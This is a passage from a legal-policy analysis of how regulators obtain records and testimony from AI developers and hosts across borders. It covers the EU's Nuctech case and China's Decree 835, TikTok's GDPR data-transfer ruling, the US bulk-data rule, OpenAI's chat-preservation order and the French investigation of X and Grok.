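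The host may also store the training data and copies of the weights. If the developer holds the encryption keys, the host can hand over only unreadable files. The host has no record of why managers approved a release or dropped a safety test, unless the developer keeps its email and documents on the same cloud.

Canada's bill would give an investigator only a small part of this information. Its definition of subscriber information includes a customer's name, account numbers, and the types and dates of service, so a reply might show that a company rented AI chips from March to June. The definition does not clearly cover the number of chips. Transmission data could show when someone moved a very large file out of the data centre, which might matter in a case about stolen weights.

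### Powers that depend on a crime

Most of these tools are for criminal investigations, but some are available to officials other than the police. The powers in Canada's bill would be available to a "public officer", including officials who enforce federal statutes, if they suspect an offence. An official enforcing a future Canadian AI law could therefore use them if breaking that law were an offence, but not for routine compliance checks.

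Under American law, what investigators can obtain depends partly on the type of data. Investigators need a criminal warrant for the content of a customer's files, but an agency with subpoena powers, such as the FTC, can demand basic account records, including the length and type of service and how the customer paid. Since the CLOUD Act, the agency should be able to get those records from an American host even when they are stored abroad. British and Australian authorities can send orders under their agreements with the United States only in cases of serious crime, so Ofcom and eSafety could not use the agreements to check a developer's safety claims.

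An AI regulator that wants a host's records usually has to rely on its own statute. The AI Office's statute does not let it question hosts. Ofcom can question them under its statute, but if it wrote to a host's British subsidiary, it would face the same dispute over control as the Canadian police did.

A foreign AI regulator would be worse off in France than the RCMP. Law 68-678 covers administrative proceedings as well as criminal ones, but the treaty route that France offered Canada is for criminal cases. Unless its country had a separate agreement with France, a regulator in Seoul or London might have no lawful way to get an answer from OVHcloud about a customer's training run, or from Mistral about its own models. The AI Office would not have this problem, because the law makes an exception for disclosures that other legislation requires, and EU law applies in France.

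## The EU's demand for Nuctech's mailboxes, and China's prohibition

EU law can override the French blocking statute but not Chinese law, and some of the developers that the AI Office regulates keep their records in China. The European Commission has tried to get records out of China by demanding them from the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese company that makes security scanners. Although Nuctech doesn't make AI, its case tests whether an EU regulator can use a local subsidiary to obtain records that the parent company holds in China. Since May 2026, it has also tested what happens when the Chinese government forbids anyone to comply.

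### Twenty-one mailboxes

The Law Society of Ireland's *Temu 'obstructed EU inspection' in Dublin* (2026) explains that the EU has long policed the subsidies its member states pay to companies, while subsidies from other governments went unchecked. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which took effect in 2023, lets the Commission investigate foreign subsidies too. In April 2024 the Commission carried out its first unannounced inspection under the Regulation, spending four days at Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands.

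The officials asked for the mailboxes of several employees there, all of them Chinese citizens, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court order highlights the European Commission's extensive dawn raid powers* (2024). Nuctech refused, saying the emails were on its parent company's servers in China. The Commission told the subsidiaries to preserve the mailboxes and hand them over by 27 May, when the inspection was due to resume. On 29 May the subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it while the case went on.

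The court's president refused to suspend the demand on 12 August 2024. In March 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Nuctech's appeal. Nuctech said it accepted the decision "with disappointment but respect", according to Reuters' *Chinese security firm Nuctech loses appeal against EU inspection*. On 11 December 2025 the Commission moved to an in-depth investigation. Nuctech replied that it had "always operated independently", according to Xinhua's *Chinese firm Nuctech, China business chamber criticize "unfair" EU foreign subsidy probes* (2025).

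The Commission may have had to open that investigation without the mailboxes, because the two sides were still arguing about them when the General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. Nuctech's law firm, VBB, writes in *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) that there are 21 mailboxes and that Nuctech archived them in China before it had any reason to expect an inspection. Nuctech also defended its freedom to organise its IT as it liked, according to Crofts (2026) in *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*. The Commission's lawyers answered that companies active in the EU must not hinder the policing of foreign subsidies. No final judgment had appeared by early December.

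### The court's three premises

The fullest judicial reasoning on the dispute is therefore still the president's order of August 2024, the EU General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024). Its author, Marc van der Woude, had to decide only whether Nuctech had an arguable case, whether waiting for judgment would do it serious and irreparable harm, and whose interests weighed more. He relied on three premises:

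1. The Commission may demand information from companies outside the EU if their conduct has substantial effects inside it.
2. Nuctech's subsidiaries had not shown that the emails were out of their reach.
3. The subsidiaries had not shown that Chinese law obliged them to refuse.

The premise about effects comes from competition law. In a case about the chipmaker Intel, the EU courts had accepted that EU rules apply to conduct anywhere that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. Van der Woude inferred that the Commission must be able to ask companies abroad for the information it needs to apply those rules. Otherwise, he wrote, companies would have a reason to store data outside the EU to thwart investigators.

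That inference is open to question, because a demand backed by fines comes close to enforcement, as the American judges thought in the Saint-Gobain case. In the BMW case, the British Court of Appeal made the same inference as Van der Woude. His case was easier than Saint-Gobain or BMW, because the Commission had delivered its demand to a Polish and a Dutch company at their offices. The Regulation requires China's cooperation for an inspection in Beijing.

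The premise about access concerns what the staff in Warsaw and Rotterdam could open. The subsidiaries argued that a request about data in China was for their parent to answer. But they did not claim that their staff were unable to read the emails on laptops connected to the Chinese servers, and the staff had used these mailboxes for daily work in the EU. This test requires less of a subsidiary than the control test does, since the Dutch company was asked only to open what its own employees could open, not to give its parent orders.

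Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) takes the order to mean that the EU may demand anything its investigators could technically open from a European office. Van der Woude's finding was somewhat narrower. He found that Nuctech had not explained why it lacked access, which leaves open whether a company that could explain this would have to comply. Nuctech may be trying to provide that explanation by emphasizing archiving, since its Rotterdam staff may no longer be able to open an archived mailbox. The Regulation covers only records "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", and the final judgment may depend on how the court reads those words.

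The subsidiaries said that complying could lead to punishment under several Chinese statutes, including up to seven years in prison for passing on state secrets. Van der Woude replied that each statute forbade only disclosure without official approval. Nuctech had not shown that it had asked for approval, or that any of the mailboxes contained a state secret. The other penalties were mostly fines, for which a court could later award compensation.

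The Court of Justice considered only whether the matter was urgent, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*. It agreed that Nuctech had not proved the risk of serious harm in China, so it did not rule on the premises about effects and access.

Van der Woude also had a reason for discounting Chinese law that did not depend on proof. He wrote that the Commission's decision had to be judged under EU law, and that a company that chose to do business in the EU could not "in principle" rely on another country's rules to resist the decision. He accepted that a court might "exceptionally" have to weigh the risk of punishment abroad, but found that the Commission's interest would prevail even then.

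### Decree 835

On 7 April 2026, a week before the hearing, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued Decree 835, on countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states. It took effect the same day. The decree ranks below laws passed by the National People's Congress but above the blocking rules the Commerce Ministry issued in 2021 (Mei, 2026, *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*).

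The decree lets the Justice Ministry declare a foreign measure improper. The ministry considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has enough connection to the matter, and whether the measure harms China's sovereignty, security or development interests or the rights of its citizens and companies. It may also consider other factors.

The ministry first used this power on 15 May, against the EU's "cross-border investigative actions" in the Nuctech case. Its spokesperson said the EU had demanded broad and unnecessary information located in China. The Commerce Ministry said the EU had also compelled Chinese banks to cooperate. The notice forbids any organisation or individual to implement the EU's measures or help to implement them.

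The prohibition therefore extends well beyond Nuctech's Chinese parent, to the subsidiaries in Warsaw and Rotterdam and, on Geopolitechs' reading, to lawyers, technicians and service providers of any nationality. A Dutch IT contractor who copied the mailboxes for the Commission would breach the notice, although China could do little to a contractor with no business there. Nuctech's staff face more risk because they are Chinese citizens and presumably expect to return to China.

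The notice is less clear about which documents it covers. Both ministries complained about demands for information in China, and the notice refers to "cross-border" actions, so the Warsaw office could probably still hand over contracts kept on its own premises.

Punishments range from orders to correct the breach and administrative fines to restrictions on trade, government contracts, data transfers and travel, according to Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues (2026), in *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as "Unjustified"*. China can also put foreigners who promote or take part in an improper measure on a list of "malicious entities", freeze their assets in China and bar them from entering the country.

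Under Article 8, a Chinese citizen or organisation that loses money because somebody else complied with the foreign measure can also sue for damages in a Chinese court. If the Dutch subsidiary handed over emails about a loan from a Chinese bank and the Commission used them against the bank's other customers, the bank might sue the subsidiary or the law firm that sent the files.

An affected company can escape the prohibition only by asking the Justice Ministry for an exemption under Article 5. The EU's own blocking statute, adopted in 1996 against certain American sanctions, is similar. It forbids European companies to comply with them, offers exemptions to companies that would suffer serious damage, and lets companies sue for their losses. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* counts the EU's blocking statute among the "do-not-comply" rules that now cause such conflicts.

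The ministry issued a second notice on 19 August, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026). It concerned the Commission's investigation of a $2.5 billion bid by the Chinese online retailer JD.com for Ceconomy, the German owner of the MediaMarkt and Saturn shops. A Commerce Ministry spokesman said the EU had demanded extensive information from banks in China, some of it unrelated to the investigation, according to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026).

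### The older Chinese rules

Even before the decree, Chinese companies could not answer foreign authorities freely. Several older laws require official approval before evidence or data leaves the country, as the table shows.

| Law | What it restricts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law on International Criminal Judicial Assistance (2018) | Giving evidence or help to foreign criminal proceedings | Organisations and individuals in China |
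| Civil Procedure Law | Collecting evidence in China | Foreign authorities and individuals |
| Data Security Law (2021), Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies | Organisations and individuals in China |
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021), Article 41 | Giving personal information stored in China to the same bodies | Whoever handles the information |
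| Law on Safeguarding State Secrets, Article 28 | Sending state secrets out of China | Everyone |
| Decree 835 (2026) | Helping to carry out a foreign measure that the Justice Ministry has declared improper | Everyone |

Article 36 of the Data Security Law matters most to a regulator. The judicial-assistance law covers only criminal cases, whereas Article 36 refers to foreign law enforcement bodies, which probably include any regulator that can impose fines. Article 36 applies whether or not the data are sensitive. A company that breaches it can be fined up to 5 million yuan, roughly €600,000, and lose its business licence.

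A company in China could satisfy these laws by asking for approval, and it could tell the foreign regulator that it was waiting for an answer. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* concluded from the 2024 order that companies might have to seek clearance in China or risk penalties from both the EU and China. Under Decree 835, the ministry instead prohibits everyone from complying first, and a company that wants to cooperate then has to apply for an exception.

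### What a formal order changes

The notice of 15 May gives Nuctech better evidence for the argument it lost in 2024. Van der Woude had complained that the subsidiaries did not explain why Chinese law was relevant to companies established in the EU. The notice applies to everyone, including the subsidiaries, and they no longer need to show that a mailbox contains state secrets. Geopolitechs similarly says that a company can now tell a court that its government has forbidden it to cooperate.

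But the notice does not prove that Nuctech has no choice, because the company can ask for an exemption. The Commission can again ask whether Nuctech applied and whether Beijing refused. If the Justice Ministry turned down a serious application, that would fill the gap in Nuctech's proof. A judge might still ask whether the risk of punishment was real, as the Ontario judge did about the French blocking statute in the OVHcloud case. Decree 835 is too new to have much of an enforcement record to help answer that.

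Timing is another difficulty for Nuctech. Under EU law, a court judges a decision by the facts known when the Commission adopted it, as Van der Woude noted in his order. The Commission adopted the inspection decision in April 2024, two years before the decree, so the notice should make little difference to the main case. It could matter more if Nuctech challenged a later demand or a fine, or applied again for a suspension.

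Even with perfect proof, Nuctech would have to overcome Van der Woude's broader view that Chinese law is no defence against an EU demand. Mei expects the Commission to ignore the notice, and points out that neither EU nor Chinese law excuses a company's conduct because a foreign government ordered it. American courts have sometimes been more accommodating. In 2021 a federal appeals court in New York threw out a price-fixing verdict against Chinese makers of vitamin C because Chinese law had required them to coordinate their prices. But that case concerned the companies' conduct on the market, and American judges are less accommodating when a foreign law prohibits the disclosure of evidence.

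The EU courts also have a practical reason to enforce such demands. Van der Woude worried that companies controlled from abroad would gain an advantage over European ones if they could keep their data out of reach. If a home government's notice were a complete defence, any government could give its companies that advantage by issuing one. But the EU expects foreign courts to take its own blocking statute seriously, which is awkward if its judges give no weight to China's.

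The most likely result is a compromise on penalties. A court might uphold the demand but reduce the fine for a company that had applied for an exemption in good faith. Nuctech would then pay a fine because of its government's decision, and the Commission would still not have the emails.

### Adverse inference and the Temu case

The Commission can decide against Nuctech without the emails. If a company fails to cooperate, Article 16 of the Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the Commission decide on the facts available, and the result may be less favourable to the company than if it had cooperated. If a company withholds information needed to determine whether a public payment benefited it, the Commission may assume that it did. This is an *adverse inference*, an assumption that the facts a company refuses to disclose are unfavourable to it.

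Geopolitechs traces the Commission's use of this method against Chinese exporters to a 2010–2011 investigation of coated paper. Chinese banks withheld their internal records on loans to the paper makers, citing confidentiality rules. The Commission replaced the Chinese interest rates with much higher ones from elsewhere and counted the difference as a subsidy. The exporters lost in court. In a 2017 steel case, the Commission reasoned that if it could not check whether loans were on market terms, it would assume they were not. In 2023 the General Court approved the same approach in a case about glass-fibre fabrics.

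Those cases arose under an older law on subsidised imports, so they do not bind the courts on the newer Regulation, but they suggest that a Chinese prohibition can hurt the company it is meant to protect. For example, Nuctech might have emails showing that it got no special treatment from state banks, and the notice would stop it from using them.

An adverse inference is most useful when the regulator can estimate the missing fact, as it can with an interest rate. An AI regulator could do this with some facts about a model. If a developer refused to disclose how much computation it used in training, officials could estimate it from the model's size and performance, and the AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. Nobody could estimate what an internal safety test found or why managers ignored it. The AI Act also has no equivalent of Article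 16, so the Commission would have to fine the developer for refusing or restrict the model.

The Commission can also fine a company for obstructing an inspection, and may soon fine Temu, a Chinese-owned online shop. From 2 to 5 December 2025 officials searched the Dublin offices of Temu's operating company, WhaleCo, for evidence of Chinese subsidies. On 31 July 2026 the Commission sent WhaleCo and its parent, PDD Holdings, a document setting out its concern that they might have obstructed the search, according to the European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Grounds to Temu over possible obstruction of inspection*. Euronews' *Temu accused of obstructing EU inspection in Ireland* (2026) describes the accusation as a failure to hand over information during the inspection. Temu (2026) says it "complied with all the requests" and never received distorting subsidies.

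The maximum fine is 1% of annual turnover, according to Landauro's *Temu hit with EU charges for not cooperating in December raid*. PDD's 2024 revenue was about 394 billion yuan, so the maximum would be around half a billion euros if the Commission counted the whole group, far more than the French or Chinese fines for disclosing data. The Regulation also allows penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Temu has some reason to take the threat seriously, since the Commission had fined it €200 million in May under the Digital Services Act for poorly assessing the risk of illegal products, according to Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026).

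To fine Temu for obstruction, the Commission must find that the company hindered the search, but it need not prove that Temu received a subsidy. The Commission's findings were still preliminary when it published them.

### A Chinese AI developer with an EU office

Suppose a model developer in Hangzhou has a sales office in Amsterdam, and the Commission suspects it of using Chinese state money to undercut European rivals. The Commission could inspect the Amsterdam office under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, although the AI Act's rules on model providers give it no such power. If the final judgment follows Van der Woude's order, the officials could ask for whatever the Amsterdam staff can open from their desks, including their email, shared folders and any test results that headquarters had sent them for customers. They probably could not get the training logs or the engineers' messages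 in Hangzhou, unless accounts in Amsterdam gave access to them.

An engineer on secondment from Hangzhou might also be able to tell the inspectors about a training run that no document in Amsterdam describes. But if Beijing had issued a notice like the one for Nuctech, a Chinese engineer who answered could face a fine or travel restrictions at home.

A developer that foresaw this could block its European staff's access to any data they did not need. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) discusses separating data within a group as an issue the order raises. Van der Woude was concerned with companies that store data abroad and still use them in Europe, so a real separation might work. The Amsterdam office would become less useful, because its staff could not answer a customer's technical questions without asking colleagues in Hangzhou.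 If the developer separated the data after receiving an order to preserve its records, the Commission would probably treat this as obstruction.

The developer itself has a duty to answer the AI Office's requests, regardless of what data its staff in Europe can access. But a full answer would usually contain data stored in China, so the developer would probably need Chinese approval under the Data Security Law even without a notice under Decree 835.

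China's first two notices both concerned subsidies, and the government might hesitate before issuing one against the AI Office. Nuctech could refuse to hand over 21 mailboxes and go on selling scanners while the courts considered the case, but a model developer that refused to answer safety questions would risk losing the EU market for that model, which Beijing presumably does not want for its own companies. Beijing could instead use exemptions to let safety documents through while withholding source code or training data. To get an exemption, the developer would probably have to show Chinese officials the EU's questions and its proposed answers, so Beijing would learn the AI Office's concerns before the AI Office got a reply.

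If the developer has published the model's weights, as many Chinese developers have, the AI Office can download the model and test it without asking anyone in China. It would still need the developer for records of how engineers trained and tested the model, and for the engineers' own accounts.

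## TikTok's engineers in China and the rules on data transfer

A Chinese developer might cut its Amsterdam staff off from headquarters' files to keep those files from EU inspectors. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, can require the reverse by stopping staff in China from opening files about Europeans. It also limits what a company in Europe may send to a foreign regulator. The law therefore affects where a developer can employ engineers and what a regulator abroad can learn from them. The leading case on engineers' access to data concerns TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance.

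### Remote access from China

TikTok kept Europeans' data on servers in Singapore and the United States, and staff of ByteDance companies in China accessed it remotely. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises TikTok for the whole EU because the company has its main European establishment in Ireland. The DPC (2025) began an inquiry in September 2021 and decided on 30 April 2025 to fine TikTok €530 million and give it six months to bring the access into line with the GDPR or end it. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), this was the first enforcement of the transfer rules involving China, and the first involving remote access rather than storage.

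The GDPR restricts *data transfers*, which include letting someone in another country view personal data remotely. The DPC reasoned that remote access meant processing the data on computers in China. A computer in Beijing must receive a user's record to display it.

A company may transfer data freely to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate, such as Japan or South Korea. The Commission has made no such finding for China, so TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses, model terms in which the recipient promises to protect the data. These clauses do not bind the Chinese state. The Court of Justice's 2020 *Schrems II* judgment requires a company using them to check whether local law undermines them. If the protection is not "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, the company must add safeguards or stop the transfer.

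TikTok itself concluded that Chinese laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and national intelligence fell short of that standard. But it argued that Chinese authorities could lawfully compel only data stored in China, not its data in Singapore. That argument is hard to reconcile with the Nuctech order, in which an EU judge let the Commission demand emails stored in China because staff in Europe had not shown that they couldn't open them. A Chinese court that reasoned the same way could demand any data that TikTok's engineers could open in Beijing.

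The DPC found that TikTok had failed to prove that European data was safe. It did not find that Chinese officials had seen any of the data, and TikTok says they never asked for it. TikTok had assessed the risk several times, but the DPC judged the assessments inadequate, according to Mondaq's *Data transfers in 2025*. The DPC fined TikTok €485 million for that failure and another €45 million for a privacy policy that, until December 2022, did not name China or explain that staff there could view the data.

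### TikTok's wrong answer

For more than three years TikTok told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it stored no European data in China. In February 2025 it discovered that a limited amount had been stored on servers there, and it told the DPC in April. By then the DPC had sent its draft decision to the other European regulators. TikTok said it had since deleted the data. The DPC limited its decision to remote access from China, the only kind of transfer it had investigated, and expressed "deep concern" about the inaccurate information.

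In July 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a second inquiry into TikTok's storage of European users' data in China, according to *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited's transfers* (2025). The inquiry also covers TikTok's duty to cooperate with the regulator under Article 31 of the GDPR, so the DPC is now also investigating TikTok's earlier answers.

The DPC learned about the servers only because TikTok told it, and even a cooperative company can misreport its own systems by mistake. An AI regulator that asks where a developer keeps its users' conversations faces the same problem. It can reduce the risk by asking for network records and access logs, which may reveal errors that the developer would repeat in a written assurance.

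### Five years on

TikTok appealed in May 2025. Under Irish law an appeal automatically suspends a fine but not an order to change conduct, so TikTok asked the High Court in Dublin to suspend the order too. PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal* reports that compliance would have cut off thousands of employees in China from European data. TikTok said complying would cost billions of euros and that it would lose expertise as staff relocated or lost their jobs. The DPC answered that the transfers put the fundamental rights of 159 million monthly users at risk.

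In *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (2025), Mr Justice Rory Mulcahy accepted that TikTok would probably incur very significant costs, but he did not count hardship to the employees and their families as a loss to TikTok. He suspended the order in November 2025. TikTok had to tell its users about the decision in plain language and do what it could to have the appeal heard by March 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok*. The Supreme Court left the suspension in place in April 2026.

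The main judgment, in June 2026, upheld the findings against TikTok. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the court held that a company must be able to show that its assessment of foreign law is adequate. The regulator can find a breach by pointing to a gap in that assessment, without studying the foreign law itself. This saves a great deal of work for a regulator with few experts on Chinese law.

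But the judge also found two errors. The DPC had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and it had not explained why Project Clover, TikTok's programme of extra safeguards for European data, didn't justify a milder order. He cancelled the orders and sent the question back to the DPC. Halpin reports in *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* that the DPC's chair, Des Hogan, told Reuters that any new sanction would start the process again and that TikTok could appeal again.

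The fine is also unsettled. In July the High Court sent the EU's Court of Justice four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. Such delays are common in Ireland, where a court must confirm a privacy fine before the company has to pay it. The DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Almost five years after the inquiry began, TikTok could still let staff in China access European data.

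### Transfer and direct collection

Under guidelines the European Data Protection Board completed in 2023, the transfer rules apply when an organisation subject to the GDPR passes data to a separate company or other body outside the EU. TikTok's Irish company met these conditions because the engineers worked for separate ByteDance companies in China.

If a person in Lyon types a question into DeepSeek's website, the text goes straight to DeepSeek in China. Nobody in Europe exports it, so by the Board's test there is no transfer. Christakis doubts Berlin's case against DeepSeek for this reason.

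Oddly, this distinction means that a company that routes data through a European office must prove that Chinese law does not threaten the data, while a company without one may not have to. The GDPR still applies to a company with no European office, so DeepSeek must keep the data secure, tell users where it goes and have a legal basis for using it. A regulator could treat exposure to Chinese intelligence laws as a security failing. The transfer rules may also apply if DeepSeek passes Europeans' prompts to a separate contractor such as Volcano, as it did with Koreans' prompts. DeepSeek would then be the exporter, even though both companies are in China.

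Under the Board's test, whether the transfer rules apply can depend on which company employs an engineer. If an engineer employed by the Irish company itself opens its files during a trip to Beijing, there is no transfer because no second organisation is involved. The employer must still protect the data, and the Board notes that it may have to tell staff to leave their laptops at home. A developer that hires engineers through a Chinese subsidiary must also meet the transfer rules.

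### The American rule on bulk data

The United States restricts access from China more directly. A Justice Department rule that took effect on 8 April 2025 limits access from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to large collections of sensitive data about Americans. Under the GDPR, a company has to assess a foreign country's law for itself, whereas the American government has decided which countries are a threat. The rule applies even if users consent or their names are removed from the data.

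The rule applies once a company's dealings with someone it covers involve more than a set number of Americans within twelve months:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

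Chatbot conversations can easily exceed the health threshold. Suppose an American developer lets an engineer in Shanghai read a million conversations, each from a different American, to find out why the model gives bad answers. If one user in fifty mentioned an illness, the engineer would have access to health data on 20,000 people, twice the threshold.

The rule bans some deals outright, including the sale of such data to someone it covers. In one of its examples, an American subsidiary may not knowingly license its Chinese parent a chatbot that can reproduce the health data in its training set. The rule restricts employment but does not ban it, so the developer may hire the Shanghai engineer if it follows security requirements from the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. These aim to keep the engineer from seeing the data in identifiable or readable form. In practice the engineer could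 work on code but not on users' raw conversations. The rule restricts vendor agreements in the same way, so hiring the engineer as a contractor would not avoid these requirements.

Residence and employer matter more than nationality. The rule covers foreigners who live mainly in a listed country or who work for its government or for a company at least half owned from there. A Chinese engineer living in California counts as an American under the rule. A Chinese engineer in Paris who works for a French firm is not normally covered, but would be after moving home to Shanghai. Deliberate violations can bring up to twenty years in prison, so a cautious developer may stop hiring in China for any job that touches user data. More of the people who know how the company handles such data would then work outside China, in countries where a regulator can question them more easily.

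### A Paris engineer's messages

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's judgment or regulator's decision ordering a company to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. But the article leaves open the GDPR's "other grounds for transfer", and companies have long disagreed about how far these let them disclose data without such an agreement. In guidelines finalised in June 2025, the European Data Protection Board concluded that Article 48 does not forbid every disclosure without one, but does not by itself permit disclosure either. The company needs a legal basis for handing over the data and a separate ground for sending it abroad.

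Suppose the FTC is investigating whether an American AI developer misled customers about safety. An engineer in the developer's Paris office told colleagues in chat messages why the team had skipped a test, and the FTC orders the French subsidiary to produce the messages. They are personal data because they show what a named person thought and did. One may also mention that a colleague was ill.

A treaty is unlikely to help, because the EU's agreement with the United States on mutual legal assistance covers regulators only when they are investigating with a view to criminal prosecution or a referral to prosecutors. An FTC inquiry into consumer deception usually ends in a civil order.

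The subsidiary then needs another legal basis. It cannot rely on a legal obligation, because the GDPR recognises only obligations under EU or member-state law. The engineer's consent is a doubtful basis, since an employee can hardly refuse an employer freely. That leaves the company's legitimate interest in avoiding punishment in America, which it must weigh against the engineer's rights. In 2019, when considering American warrants for users' data under the CLOUD Act, the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor thought the individual's rights would outweigh that interest. A few work messages about a safety test intrude less on private life than a customer's emails, so the company's interest might prevail here.

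The messages would have to be sent under one of the narrow exceptions in Article 49. The most useful covers transfers necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, and the preamble to the GDPR extends it to procedures before regulators. It suits a developer defending itself better than one answering questions about somebody else. There is also an exception for important reasons of public interest, but the EU's own interest in safe AI is not enough to meet it. The Board requires EU or national law to recognise the interest in this kind of cooperation, for example through an agreement that provides for it.

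Even then, the company can send only what is necessary, and only occasionally. The Board advises companies to consider first whether anonymous data would be enough, and if not, whether data with names replaced by codes would be. The subsidiary might send forty messages about the test, remove the remark about the illness and call the author "Engineer 3". The FTC would learn why the team skipped the test, but it would have to justify a further request to learn whom to question. The subsidiary would also have to deal with the French blocking statute.

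The GDPR allows fines for an unlawful transfer of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This gives it more force than the French statute, whose fines are far smaller. A foreign judge looking for evidence that the GDPR is enforced would find the TikTok fine.

The FTC might not need the subsidiary, because many American groups keep staff messages on one system in the United States. The European Commission's adequacy decision for the United States covers American companies that certify that they follow a set of privacy principles, so the French office can send ordinary staff data to a certified parent. Those principles let the parent answer lawful demands from American authorities, and the FTC can order it to produce the messages from its own servers. If the messages are only in Paris and the parent asks for them because of the FTC's demand, the Board treats sending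 them to the parent as a transfer that must satisfy the GDPR. How easily the FTC can obtain the messages may therefore depend on where the company set up its chat system.

The GDPR would place little restriction on testimony the engineer gave from memory in an unrecorded conversation, because it covers data on computers and in organised files. The engineer could still face punishment under the French blocking statute.

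### OpenAI's deleted chats

Preserving data can conflict with the GDPR even if nobody transfers it. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to erase. The *New York Times* and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall were especially likely to delete their conversations.

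OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered users outside the United States as well as Americans, and it affected OpenAI's consumer services and many business customers who reached its models through an API, though not its Enterprise or Education products. The GDPR gives Europeans a right to have their data erased. A company may refuse if EU law or the law of an EU country requires it to keep the data, but an American order does not meet that condition. It may also refuse if it needs the data for legal claims. OpenAI could rely on that exception for conversations that reproduced *Times* articles, but it is much harder to justify keeping everyone's deleted chats because a few might be relevant. Article 48 gave Europeans little help because the order, at that stage, required OpenAI only to store the chats, not to disclose them.

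OpenAI complied with the order while challenging it, and District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its objection in June. In a public Q&A, OpenAI answered the question of whether the order violated the GDPR by saying that it had to follow the law and that the publishers' demand did not match its privacy standards. Its general duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to retain what it had already saved.

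The publishers then asked for a sample of 20 million conversations from OpenAI's existing logs. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but Wang ordered it to produce them with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. Removing the details protects users and still lets the publishers check how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Doing the same would work less well for the FTC in Paris, because a regulator trying to find out who cancelled a safety test needs that person's name.

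## The French summons to Elon Musk over X and Grok

Investigators who have all of an engineer's messages may still have questions that only the engineer can answer. The most prominent recent attempt to question people abroad about an AI system came in a French criminal investigation of the social network X and the chatbot Grok. Paris prosecutors invited Elon Musk, who controls both, to an interview on 20 April 2026. The US Justice Department refused to help the prosecutors, and Musk did not attend.

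### From X's algorithm to Grok

The case began on 12 January 2025, when the prosecutors' cybercrime section received two reports alleging foreign interference through X's algorithm, according to a statement by the Paris prosecutor's office (2025). One came from a member of parliament, Éric Bothorel, and the other from a senior public official. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* that Bothorel complained of a narrowing range of views on X and of Musk's personal interventions in running it.

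In July 2025 prosecutors handed the inquiry to the gendarmerie. X said it had refused a request from the French authorities for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts. It accused the prosecutors of distorting French law. One of the offences under investigation was interfering with the operation of a data-processing system. Prosecutors usually bring that charge against hackers, but here they were applying it to X's changes to its own software.

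The prosecutors had a more conventional case over Grok, which Musk's company xAI built and offers through X. In November 2025 they began looking into a French-language post in which Grok wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Around the new year, users got Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children, and the prosecutors added those to the investigation.

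On 3 February 2026 gendarmes searched X's Paris office. According to the French law firm DDG, they were looking for technical information on X's ranking algorithms, material on Grok, data on content moderation and internal documents about how the company made decisions. The search therefore covered some of what X had refused to hand over in July. It is unclear how much of this material was in Paris, since an American company need not keep its source code in a French office.

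The same day, the prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, as the people who ran X in fact and in law at the relevant time. They also called X employees as witnesses for the week of 20 April, according to the Paris prosecutor's office (2026). Yaccarino had left X in July 2025, before the Grok posts at issue, so she could speak mainly about the algorithm. By 2026 she worked for another company, eMed, so X could not have ordered her to attend.

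### What a voluntary interview is

A voluntary interview (*audition libre*) lets French police question a suspect without arresting them. The police must first tell the person which offence they suspect. The person may stay silent and leave at any time, and may bring a lawyer if the offence carries a prison term.

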